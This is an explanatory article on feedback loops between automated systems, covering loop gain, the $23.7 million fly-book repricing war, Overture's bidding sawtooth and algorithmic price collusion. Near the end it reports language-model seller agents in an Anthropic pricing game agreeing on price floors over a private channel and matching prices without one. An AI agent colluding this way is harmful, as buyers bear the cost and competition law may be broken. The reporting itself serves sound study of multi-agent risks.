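# How an automated agent can recognize a feedback loop with another automated system

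## What it means for two automated systems to be in a loop

Many automated systems act on data that other automated systems produce. A shop's pricing program reads a competitor's prices, a server answers requests from other programs, and an AI agent (a language model that takes actions through software tools) reads messages that another agent wrote. Sometimes two systems each keep reacting to the other's reactions, which creates a feedback loop. Such loops have driven prices, network traffic and stock trades to levels nobody intended, even when both systems followed their rules correctly.

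Two systems are *coupled* when each one's output changes what the other does next. A *feedback loop* is a circuit in which a system's output returns, through another system, as its own input. In the textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) use "closed loop" for systems that influence each other in a cycle, and "open loop" for the same systems once someone breaks the cycle. They warn that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular in a closed loop, because each system's behavior explains the other's, and they advise analyzing the pair as a whole.

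Feedback is often useful. A thermostat uses it to hold a room near a chosen temperature, and the body uses two hormones with opposite effects to keep blood glucose roughly constant. But feedback can also produce oscillation or runaway growth, and a very small model is enough to show when this happens.

### A model with two numbers

Suppose system A sets a quantity x to a times y, and system B then sets y to b times x. The quantities could be two prices or two message rates. One round consists of one move by each system, so a round turns y into b × a × y. After n rounds,

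yₙ = (ab)ⁿ × y₀

The product ab is the *loop gain*: the factor by which one full trip around the loop multiplies a small change. Starting from 100, three different loop gains give these values:

| Rounds | Gain 1.2 | Gain 0.8 | Gain −1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | −110 |
| 2 | 144 | 64 | 121 |
| 3 | 173 | 51 | −133 |
| 10 | 619 | 11 | 259 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 1 | 673 |

With a gain of 1.2, the value grows without limit, which is called *runaway*. With 0.8, the disturbance dies out. In the negative case, x and y can be read as distances from a usual level, so −110 means 110 below normal. For example, a seller might raise its price when demand is above normal, while shopping programs cut their demand when the price is above normal. Each round then reverses the deviation, and because 1.1 is larger than 1, each swing is wider than the last. In general, a disturbance grows if the size of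 the gain is greater than 1, and the value swings back and forth if the gain is negative.

Loop gain depends on both systems. Suppose system A sets its price at 0.9 times B's, and B sets its price at 4/3 times A's. A undercuts B by 10 percent every time, but both prices rise because the loop gain, the product of the two multipliers, is 1.2. An operator who inspected only A's program would find nothing wrong with it. The two repricing programs that raised the price of a book on flies to $23.7 million had this structure.

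Either party can end the growth alone if it can change its own number. If A lowers a from 0.9 to 0.7, the loop gain drops to about 0.93 and prices start to fall, even though B keeps the same rule. This is a simple case of *de-escalation*, a change in an agent's behavior that lowers the loop gain or ends the exchange.

*Delay* is the time a change takes to travel around all or part of the loop. It determines how fast the loop runs. Twenty rounds take almost three weeks at one round a day and a fiftieth of a second at one round a millisecond. Delay can also make a stable loop unstable. For example, a controller might subtract 1.2 times the measured error each round. With fresh measurements, an error of 100 becomes −20, then 4, then −0.8. If every measurement is one round old, the controller keeps correcting an error that has already changed, and the error reaches successive peaks of 100, −140,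 191 and −255. Åström and Murray describe the practical remedy in a good thermostat, which switches the heater off slightly before the room reaches the target because heat already on its way will warm the room the rest of the way.

A loop also needs a *trigger*, the event that starts it. The *sustaining effect* is the reaction that keeps the loop going after the trigger has gone. In the table, the trigger is the initial 100. Subtracting 100 after round 20 of the runaway case leaves 3,734, which still grows by a fifth each round. Finding and fixing the trigger may therefore not stop the loop.

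### Loops that settle, and loops that only repeat

The model assumes a constant loop gain. In real systems the gain often depends on how far the loop has already escalated, and the loop can then settle into a stable but bad state. Suppose the gain is 0.8 while the value is below 1,000 and 1.2 above that, up to a ceiling of 10,000. A surge to 900 fades away, but a surge to 1,100 reaches the ceiling within 13 rounds and stays there. Subtracting the original 1,100 leaves 8,900, which is still above the threshold, so the value climbs back. Someone has to push it below 1,000 before the system can recover on its own.

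Engineers of large computer services know this pattern as a *metastable failure*, an overload that persists after its trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system "vulnerable" if it copes with its normal load but a temporary overload can push it into lasting failure. Whether it fails depends on how vulnerable it is at that moment and on the trigger's size and duration. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the way engineers join components together. Each component responds to a shock in a way that would stabilize it in isolation but destabilizes its neighbor. The components then use their capacity trying to stabilize instead of doing useful work.

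The model also leaves out exchanges in which nothing grows. If one program switches a setting on whenever it finds it off, and another switches it off whenever it finds it on, the two can continue indefinitely. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical market version. A small discount draws many shopping agents to one seller at once. The seller responds by raising its price, the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, and that seller raises its price too. This kind of loop is easy to miss because every price can stay within a normal range while the switching goes on, so an alarm for extreme prices would not go off. The switching still wastes computing, fees or time.

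### When the rules themselves change

So far A and B have followed fixed rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that also adapt. This survey of how groups of AI agents can fail lists feedback loops as one of several "destabilising dynamics". The others are cycles, chaos, abrupt shifts in a group's overall behavior after a small change in conditions, and poor performance when other agents' changes create situations unlike those in training. According to the survey, a loop can dampen behavior as well as amplify it. Its main example, the 2010 flash crash, stands out for its speed, since competition favors trading programs that act much faster than the people who oversee them.

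Hammond and colleagues describe a group of agents as a set of equations. With fixed strategies, only the agents' actions and the state of their environment vary. When agents learn, their strategies also vary, in ways that depend on the learning method and its settings. In the two-number model, this means that a and b change. Suppose both start at 0.9, for a loop gain of 0.81, and each agent raises its own number by 2 percent a round because stronger reactions have worked better. After the sixth increase, the loop gain is above 1. A tester who watched only the first few rounds would have seen disturbances shrink and might have declared the pair safe.

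Learning systems in a loop can also fail to settle on a strategy. In Q-learning, a standard method, a program estimates the value of each action by trial and error. A single Q-learner finds the best strategy under modest conditions, but several with partly conflicting goals can cycle between strategies, because each one's best move depends on what the others have just learned.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of this work concerns small abstract games and simple learning programs, and in early 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. A loop can also run away when the systems follow fixed rules, and every runaway in the table above comes from constant numbers. Adaptation can make a stable loop unstable later, with no outside trigger.

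A language model that has finished training falls somewhere in between. Its parameters stay fixed, but its replies depend on the conversation so far. In a small example from *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) sent GPT-2, an early and very weak language model, the same five questions in two orders. In one order, it agreed that hurting people is fun. In the reverse order, which opened with a question about vaccines, it answered the same question with one "Yes" and then a string of "No". A counterpart measuring such a model's "a" would get different values at different points in the conversation.

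### What one agent can tell from inside

An agent in a loop often has only a record of its own actions and observations. In the earlier pair with a = 0.9 and b = 4/3, A reads B's price as 100 and sets its own at 90. It then reads 120 and sets 108, reads 144 and sets 129.60, and reads 172.80 and sets 155.52.

At least three explanations fit this record. B may be setting its price at 4/3 of A's. B may be raising its price by 20 percent a round on a schedule, regardless of what A charges. Or B may be passing on costs that are rising by 20 percent a round. A always charges 0.9 times B's last price, so 4/3 of A's price is the same number as 1.2 times B's last price in every round, and even a thousand rounds of prices would not distinguish these explanations.

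The explanations lead to different predictions only if A departs from its own rule. Suppose A reads 120 but keeps its price at 90. A rival that reacts to A will post 120 again, while a rival on a schedule will post 144. A deliberate change of this kind is called a *perturbation test*.

Economists face a similar difficulty when they ask why members of a group behave alike. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls it the reflection problem and compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move together. The movements alone cannot show whether the image drives the person, the person drives the image, or some outside stimulus moves both. To tell, the observer needs to know something about optics and people, which more watching will not provide. For a pricing agent, the equivalent might be knowing that the rival seller uses a program that copies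 competitors' prices.

When several agents learn at once, an agent may also mistake a rival's response to its own last move for a shift in the market. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that each agent in this situation perceives its environment as non-stationary, meaning that the environment's behavior keeps changing. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, describes the problem as worst when agents train and act on local information only. The problem eases when agents have access to each other's intentions or to a central source of information, but competing companies' agents will often have neither.

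An agent also cannot infer a loop from changes in its own behavior. Li and colleagues ran two identical copies of GPT-2 for 200 rounds, with and without messages between them. In isolation, about 4 percent of a copy's outputs fell into one category. When a copy received messages from a partner that ignored its replies, the share rose to about 25 percent. Recorded messages from a third copy had about the same effect, and when both copies received each other's messages, both shifted in a similar way. A copy that received messages therefore changed in much the same way whether or not anything was reacting to it. Those percentages may not carry over to current agents, which are far more capable and can reason about who they are interacting with.

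### Noticing, being able to stop, and choosing to stop

An agent can recognize a loop and still remain in it. To end the loop, the agent also needs a way to stop and must choose to use it.

A program that multiplies a competitor's price by 0.9 has none of these. Its owner could add a monitor that detects twenty price rises in a row, but detection changes nothing unless the program can also pause, change its multiplier or alert a person. A program can also stop a runaway without detecting the loop, as a price ceiling does even though nothing in the program represents the other seller. A language-model agent that can stop replying might write that the last forty messages have achieved nothing and still send another, because its instructions require it to answer every message.

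Stopping can put an agent's owner at a disadvantage. Reid and colleagues discuss agents that draw on a shared resource, such as water in a reservoir, and argue that an organization whose agents hold back will quickly lose out to others whose agents do not. Where this is true, an agent may recognize the loop and be able to leave it, but still have good reason from its owner's point of view to continue.

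Partly for this reason, and partly because no single agent sees the whole system, Reid and colleagues place most of the controls in the shared environment. They suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, and automatic pauses when many agents start to move together. Such controls can work even if no participant has any of the three abilities. The fact that an outside rule ended a loop is therefore not evidence that either system could have recognized it.

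## Two repricing programs and a $23.7 million book

In April 2011, Amazon listed fifteen used copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book from 1992, starting at $35.54, and two new copies for more than a million dollars each. A member of the biologist Michael Eisen's lab found the listing while trying to order a spare copy. Eisen worked out the cause by reloading the page over the following days, as he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

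The two sellers were profnath and bordeebook. On the first day profnath asked $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook asked 1.270589 times as much, about $2.2 million. The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million, and by the end of that day bordeebook's had risen to $3,536,675.57, again 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen concluded from the repeated ratio that at least one seller was using a program, and he worked out the rest of the pattern from the order of the price changes. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook's changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

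Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted its price to be slightly lower than any other, such as $9.98 against $10.00. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him, since a seller that always charges 27 percent more should sell nothing. Some buyers might pay extra because bordeebook had so much good feedback, but he thought relying on them was risky for a seller that had the book in stock. He thought it more likely that bordeebook did not have the book. If a customer ordered it, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit.

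### The arithmetic of the climb

Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule is harmless. If the rival charges $100, profnath's program moves to $99.83 and stays there, and bordeebook's moves to $127.06 and stays there. Together they have a loop gain of 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so both prices rise by almost 27 percent a round. Ten rounds take the dearer copy from the first day's price to the peak:

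$2,198,177 × 1.2684¹⁰ ≈ $23.7 million

This fits the dates. Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, according to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), and the programs completed about one round a day.

Nobody recorded where the climb began. From an ordinary price of $100, the number of rounds needed is

n = ln(23,698,655.93 / 100) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52

At one round a day, the price would have taken less than eight weeks to reach $23.7 million. It would have passed $1,000 in the tenth round and $1 million in the thirty-ninth, so the loop could have run for about six weeks before anyone in Eisen's laboratory saw it.

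The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, its usual multiple of profnath's price. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a publishing blog, says profnath noticed the problem, while Eisen wrote only that somebody did.

Cutting the price did not change the loop gain. If profnath's program had gone back to multiplying by 0.9983, its next price would have been $134.74, and bordeebook's copy would have been above $23 million again after 51 rounds. For the lower price to last, one of the sellers also had to change its rule, set a limit or price the book by hand, but Eisen does not record which.

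### What the programs read and what they ignored

Each program needed only one outside number, the other seller's price. Eisen remarked that neither had a sanity check on the prices it produced. Checking sales would have shown that nobody was buying, and checking past prices would have shown that the program's own price was doubling every three days. Both programs could also have compared their prices with those of the used copies on the same page, or with a fixed maximum.

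Checking costs would have helped less. If Eisen was right about bordeebook, its cost was profnath's price, which rose with the loop. Bordeebook charged 27 percent more than that cost in every round, so a rule against selling at a loss would never have stopped it.

Eisen could identify the loop because he checked both prices many times a day and saw that hours passed between one seller's price change and the other's. Either seller could have done the same from the public page. The crash on 19 April was also an accidental perturbation test, because profnath's price broke its pattern and bordeebook's followed it down.

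### Undercutting, and the penny prices of 2014

Profnath's rule could also have driven prices down if the other seller had used it too. With each seller multiplying the other's price by 0.9983, the loop gain would be 0.9966, and prices would halve in about 204 rounds.

Many sellers instead undercut by a fixed amount. In the Amazon seller forum thread *Automated Pricing Tool*, Seller_4MlYJvoHfdkDh asked whether two programs that each price 1p below the other would cut their prices every 15 minutes until they reached their minimums. Another seller replied that they would, and that the repricing stops when one program reaches its minimum. At that pace, a fall from £20 to £12 takes 800 cuts, or a little over eight days.

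A person can also exploit such programs. A reader's comment on ChannelX, a trade news site, describes a seller of about 1,000 products who used no repricing software and lowered his prices so that rivals' programs would follow. Once the rivals had sold out at thin margins, he raised his prices again.

Some accounts put a British incident in the same category. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday 12 December 2014, RepricerExpress, a repricing tool made in Derry, cut the prices of many sellers' goods on Amazon's UK site to as little as a penny. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports that the error affected up to 75 million items and more than 2,000 sellers. One of them, the video-game shop Go2Games, was holding its Christmas party and did not notice the error right away. Amazon's warehouses automatically shipped 220 of the shop's orders. According to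 Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), customers paid £146.59 for goods worth £10,990.78.

The available evidence points to a plain software error. RepricerExpress told its clients that night that the problem was "an issue with our software". Its chief executive said in a statement, which ChannelX printed in full, that the fault had "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon". Fortune (2014) called the cause a "self-reinforcing loop", and INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a program that kept pricing slightly below competitors, but neither gives evidence for its account.

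The tool was also never supposed to go below a seller's minimum price, as Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* points out, so ordinary undercutting would have stopped there. The timing does not fit a price war either. A £50 game needs 4,999 one-penny cuts to reach 1p, and Amazon's rules at about that time allowed a seller one price update every 20 minutes. The company stopped sending wrong prices within about an hour and took several more hours to restore the old ones. It was still looking for the underlying bug two days after the incident.

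### Floors and ceilings

A floor is the lowest price a program may set, and a ceiling is the highest. If profnath had set a ceiling of $200, its price would have climbed to $200 and stayed there, and bordeebook's would have settled at $254.12. A limit on one seller's price is enough to stop both from rising, because once profnath reaches its ceiling, a further rise in bordeebook's price no longer changes profnath's, and the loop gain is zero.

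Such limits are now standard. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's free repricing tool, which works between a minimum and a maximum price that the seller chooses. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reported that Amazon UK had announced a stricter policy in the week before the penny prices. From 14 January 2015, sellers could no longer opt out of all Amazon's checks for pricing errors. They had to set limits for each product or accept Amazon's default rules, which allowed it to deactivate a listing with a suspect price.

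These controls have drawbacks. A reader of ChannelX complained that setting minimum prices one by one for thousands of existing listings would take weeks. RepricerExpress warns its clients that a blocked listing stays blocked until the seller confirms or corrects it, and that Amazon bases its default limits on past sales but does not disclose them. For a rare book with few past sales, such limits could easily flag a real rise in value as an error.

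A floor also leaves the seller at the lowest price it was willing to accept. Hillenbrand and colleagues quote one repricing company that describes listings sitting at their minimum for days. That company and others sell a remedy that raises the price back up once it reaches the floor. If a rival undercuts the new price, both prices start falling again, and they can cycle indefinitely within their limits.

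Amazon says it faced the same downward pull. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that a program called Project Nessie was meant to stop the company's price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. The US Federal Trade Commission instead alleges, in a complaint reported by Insurance Journal (2023), that Amazon used the program to find products on which other shops would follow its price increases.

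During the 2014 fault, the sellers' minimum prices gave no protection because they were settings in the same tool that sent out the wrong prices. A limit enforced by Amazon is more robust because it runs on a separate system.

### Finding repricing programs from outside

The book was found by chance, but Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) searched for repricing programs systematically in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*. They collected prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes from September to December 2014 and in August and September 2015. They compared each seller's prices for a product over time with three possible targets: the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest, and Amazon's own.

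The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two series always rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers classed a seller as probably algorithmic if the correlation with a target was at least 0.7 and statistically significant, and the seller had changed the price at least 20 times. These criteria identified 543 sellers, who made up 2.4 percent of all sellers in the data but 38 percent of those who had changed the price of some product at least 20 times. Lowering the minimum to 10 changes raised the count to 918.

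Products with algorithmic sellers had less stable prices. Chen and colleagues looked at the Buy Box, the offer behind Amazon's main purchase button, which accounted for about 82 percent of Amazon's sales. The Buy Box price never changed for 20 percent of the products without algorithmic sellers, compared with 2 percent of the products with them. Yet the researchers saw no runaway prices, and some prices stayed well above the lowest that a seller was willing to accept. This is weak evidence that runaways are rare in general, because the sample consisted of best-sellers, which usually have many competing sellers. It would not have included an out-of-print book with two new copies on offer.

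Correlation also has limits as a way to find loops:

- It cannot show which seller follows the other, or whether both are passing on the same wholesaler's price changes.
- Ranks discard the size of a change. A seller who multiplies a rival's price by 0.7 and one who multiplies it by 1.27 both get a perfect score, though the difference can decide whether a loop runs away.
- The researchers had no list of sellers who really used programs, so they could not count their false alarms or the programs they missed.

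The listed prices could be out of date. When Chen and colleagues checked five products every minute, old prices sometimes reappeared briefly after a change, probably because a new price could take up to 15 minutes to reach all of Amazon's systems. A program that read the page then could respond to a price its rival had already changed.

Comparing prices before and after a seller changes its strategy gives stronger evidence that sellers react to each other. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers who started using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. Some sellers then adopted strategies that regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Price cycles were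 still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

Hillenbrand and colleagues tested such rules in an experiment with 966 people in fixed pairs. Each person chose a starting price and rules for what to do after winning or losing the sale, and the two programs then competed for 50 periods at prices between 2 and 10. When participants built their rules without help, about a third of the programs were undercutting types, and the average market price was 3.43. Prices moved for roughly ten periods and then stayed fairly stable.

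The starting price had a large effect on final prices. The two-number model predicts this for programs that match each other's prices, because a loop gain of exactly 1 neither enlarges nor removes a price difference. A short warning about price wars raised the average price by 0.70, partly because people started higher. Advice that keeps programs out of a downward loop can therefore make buyers pay more, which is one reason competition authorities worry about collusion between pricing programs.

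## Automated bidding wars and the risk of collusion

Around 2002, programs bidding for search advertisements outbid each other a cent at a time, then cut their bids sharply and started again, often repeating this for days. The bids did not settle, though they did not keep climbing as the two booksellers' prices did. A change in the auction's rules removed the reason for the cycle. Programs can also stop competing without outside help, and their customers may then pay more.

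Overture ran the auctions to sell the advertisements beside search results on Yahoo! and MSN. Advertisers bid for a keyword, and the highest bidder's link appeared at the top. Each time someone clicked a link, the advertiser paid Overture its own latest bid, an arrangement called a first-price auction. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

### The sawtooth

An advertiser could leave the bidding to an autobidder, a program set with the most the advertiser would pay for a click. The program raised the bid a cent at a time to reach the highest position within that limit, and lowered it whenever it could do so without losing the position. If the advertiser was in first place at 80 cents and the next bid was 60 cents, the autobidder would lower the bid to 61 cents.

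*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) describes what happened when two advertisers used autobidders on the same keyword. The programs outbid each other until the price reached the lower of the two advertisers' maximum bids. The program at its limit could no longer win first place, so it cut its bid to a cent above third place. The other program could then hold first place by bidding a cent more than that, and the climb began again. Over time, the bids formed a sawtooth pattern. One chart in the paper shows 14 hours of bids from 18 July 2002, and another shows the pattern continuing for a week with occasional breaks.

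Each autobidder had a ceiling, which would have stopped the booksellers' prices from climbing. Here the ceilings kept the bids from rising without limit, but the loop continued because a program that reached its ceiling lowered its bid instead of staying there. The loop gain during the climb was 1, since raising one bid by ten cents raised the reply by ten cents. The bids rose only because each program added a cent to its rival's bid.

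Yahoo!, which bought Overture in 2003, gave Edelman and Ostrovsky every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from 15 June 2002 to 14 June 2003. The sawtooth appeared for most keywords and most of the time. When two bidders competed for the top position, the one who valued it more held it only about half the time.

The effect on Overture's revenue is less clear, though in theory the loss could be large. With a single position for sale, bids that climb from 5 cents to 60 cents bring in an average of 32.5 cents a click, while a second-price auction, which charges the winner the runner-up's bid, would bring in 60. To estimate the actual loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's revenue with what it might have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. In that auction, each advertiser pays for the value that the others lose because of its presence, and always does best by bidding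 its true valuation. They treated an advertiser's highest bid in a week as its valuation.

The alternative auction would have earned 7 to 9 percent more on keywords with ten or more bidders on average, but 24 to 34 percent less across all keywords. Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the busier keywords more relevant because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was rising. Their method also underestimates the alternative auction's revenue, since some advertisers may have valued a click at more than they ever bid. The cycle was clearly common, but these figures do not show that it cost Overture money overall.

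### Why no bid was stable

*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) gives a small example. A page has two advertising positions. The top one receives 200 clicks an hour and the lower one 100. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If the $2 advertiser always bids $2.00, the other two must bid at least $2.01 to appear on the page.

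If the $4 advertiser bids $2.01, the $10 advertiser can take the top position with $2.02. The $4 advertiser replies with $2.03, and the climb begins. Before each reply, the $4 advertiser can compare the top position at a new bid b with the lower position at $2.01. The lower position is worth 100 × (4 − 2.01), or $199 an hour, so the top position is better as long as

200 × (4 − b) > 199, which means b < 3.005

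The bids then develop as follows:

| $10 advertiser's bid | $4 advertiser's bid | $4 advertiser's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2.02 | $2.01 | $199 |
| $2.02 | $2.03 | $394 |
| $2.04 | $2.03 | $197 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| $2.98 | $2.99 | $202 |
| $3.00 | $2.99 | $101 |
| $3.00 | $2.01 | $199 |
| $2.02 | $2.01 | $199 |

Once the $10 advertiser bids $3.00, the top position would cost the $4 advertiser $3.01 and earn it only $198, so the $4 advertiser drops its bid to $2.01. The $10 advertiser is now paying $3.00 for a position it could hold for $2.02, so it cuts its bid too, and the bids start climbing again. A full cycle takes 100 bid changes. An Overture autobidder with a $4 maximum would have climbed to $4 before dropping, but the bids would have followed the same pattern.

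No pair of bids can last. For a pair to last, the lower bidder would have to bid $2.01, because it gains nothing by paying more for the lower position. The higher bidder would have to bid $2.02 for the same reason. But at those bids, the lower bidder can take the top position for $2.03 and earn far more.

Recognizing the loop would not have changed this, because the $4 advertiser would earn less by stopping alone. If the bids spend equal time at every step, it earns about $223 an hour on average from the cycle, compared with $199 if it stays at $2.01.

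A faster robot gave an advertiser a further advantage. Suppose the $10 advertiser has a robot that reacts at once, while the other two are people who can change their bids once a day. The $4 advertiser then has no reason to bid more than $2.01, because the robot would immediately outbid anything higher. Edelman and colleagues calculate that the search engine would earn at most $2.02 a click, no matter how much a click was worth to the top two advertisers. The auction therefore encouraged advertisers to spend money on faster robots, which the researchers consider wasteful.

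### Charging the next-highest bid

Google had already introduced a different payment rule in February 2002, with its AdWords Select system. Each advertiser paid the bid of the advertiser one position below, plus a small increment, usually a cent. Overture later adopted this rule.

In the example, all three advertisers can now bid what a click is worth to them. Ignoring the extra cent, the $10 advertiser pays $4 a click and earns $1,200 an hour, compared with $800 in the lower position. The $4 advertiser pays $2 a click and earns $200 an hour, and taking the top position would cost it $10 a click. Neither can save money by lowering its bid slightly, because its price depends on the next bid below its own. The search engine earns $1,000 an hour, compared with an average of about $752 during the first-price cycle.

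The new rule removed the saving that had made each cut worthwhile, so no bidder had to recognize the loop or agree to stop. But it did not always make honest bidding the best strategy. If the lower position receives 199 clicks instead of 100, the $10 advertiser earns $1,592 by bidding $3 and taking the lower position, and only $1,200 by bidding honestly. Stable bids still exist in this version, such as $10, $2.01 and $2, but advertisers may need time to find them.

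Advertisers also continued to react to each other. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked ten keywords on Google and Yahoo! about every seven minutes from 23 March to 4 April 2005. The median time an advertiser stayed at the top was 14 minutes on both sites, which seemed too short to be explained by changes in the value of a click. The researchers could not see the bids, so they could not rule out a technical cause.

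Edelman and Ostrovsky also looked at reaction times. In a run of results for "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser lost the top position seven times and had regained it by the next check each time. The other advertiser took between 14 minutes and 16 hours to return. The researchers inferred that the first used a fast robot, and the second a slow robot or a person.

### Programs that learn a truce

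The two advertisers in the worked example could have ended the cycle by colluding. If the $4 advertiser had promised to stay at $2.01, the $10 advertiser could have kept the top position for $2.02. Their combined profit would have risen from about $1,354 an hour to $1,795, enough to compensate the $4 advertiser for staying in the lower position. The search engine's revenue would have fallen from $752 to $605. Slowing the bidding might have encouraged such an agreement. Edelman and Ostrovsky considered limiting advertisers to a few bid changes a day but warned that this could make collusion easier.

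Economists define *collusion* as a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price above the competitive level, so high prices alone don't qualify. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether Q-learning programs would develop such a scheme without being instructed to and without exchanging messages.

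In the basic version, two programs set prices at the same time in each period, choosing from 15 possible prices. Each program can see both prices from the previous period. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each of its 15 possible prices after each of the 225 possible price pairs, or 3,375 entries in all. After every period it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next state)

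Here α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, set at 0.95, determines how much future profit counts. The programs choose prices at random at first, then do so less often over time.

The researchers measured the result with a profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the firms jointly earn as much as a monopolist. Across a wide range of learning settings, two programs reached between 70 and 90 percent. At the setting that the researchers studied most closely, the gain was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

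To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it return to its learned strategy. When both programs had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to supply, the rival responded by lowering its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The rival's response made more than 95 percent of the forced cuts unprofitable.

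Two further results suggest that the response was a punishment. After a small cut, both programs set prices below the forced price before recovering, which would not be expected if prices were only drifting back to their usual level. Programs without a memory of past prices could not punish a cut, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level.

So the programs had learned both to start a price war and to end one, and ending price wars helps keep prices high in this market. Calvano and colleagues think the programs learned to end them because they sometimes chose prices at random during learning. A program that punished forever would have become stuck in a price war after the first random cut.

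The main criticism is that learning takes too long. At a middle setting, it took 850,000 periods on average, or about 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that prices begin to rise much earlier. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer method, soft actor-critic, in which each experience also changes the program's estimates for nearby prices. Some pairs of programs reached collusive prices in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years at the same rate. Punishments made price cuts unprofitable in 36 percent of the simulations. In the rest, a profitable cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

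Other critics question the choice of program. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), a mathematical analysis of a two-price market, shows that programs can end up competing instead of colluding if they also update the values of prices they did not choose, using the profit those prices would have earned. Whether programs collude can also depend on the opponent. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, reports an experiment in which a program using a neural network exploited a simpler Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

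The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which Frick summarizes. Margins rose by almost a third when a station and its nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station adopted one alone. If the software had just been better at setting prices, a lone adopter should also have gained. The increase took a couple of years, much less time than the early simulations would predict. Margins alone do not show whether the programs punished price cuts.

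### Price floors by the third round

Language models can start pricing without a long period of trial and error. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes them as agents that can interpret their situation and revise their strategy on their own. Such an agent may have learned from its training data what a price war is and how sellers have avoided one.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing game in which three to eight agents competed as sellers, each paying the same wholesale price and aiming to maximize its own profit. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which products each seller would cover. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

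That agent correctly described the feedback loop before it started, and had a way and a reason to prevent it, but buyers would bear the cost. Language-model agents have also formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. This evidence is weaker than the written agreement because sellers with the same costs and product can also arrive at identical prices by competing hard. Competitive prices would be close to the wholesale price of 10, but Anthropic does not report the agents' prices, or what happened when a seller undercut the others.

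The result may also depend on how similar the agents were. In other experiments, Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choice, and it expects agents in real markets to vary more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* makes a similar point about earlier research, noting that competing firms use different models, instructions and information.

### When a truce breaks the law

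Two sellers that agree to end a price war may be breaking competition law. In the United States, the main federal provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). A violation always requires an agreement. If competitors agree to fix prices, courts presume that the agreement is harmful and do not weigh its possible benefits. Similar prices alone do not establish an agreement, because each firm may have set its own price independently. A plaintiff without direct evidence of an agreement must point to something more, such as a firm acting against its own interests.

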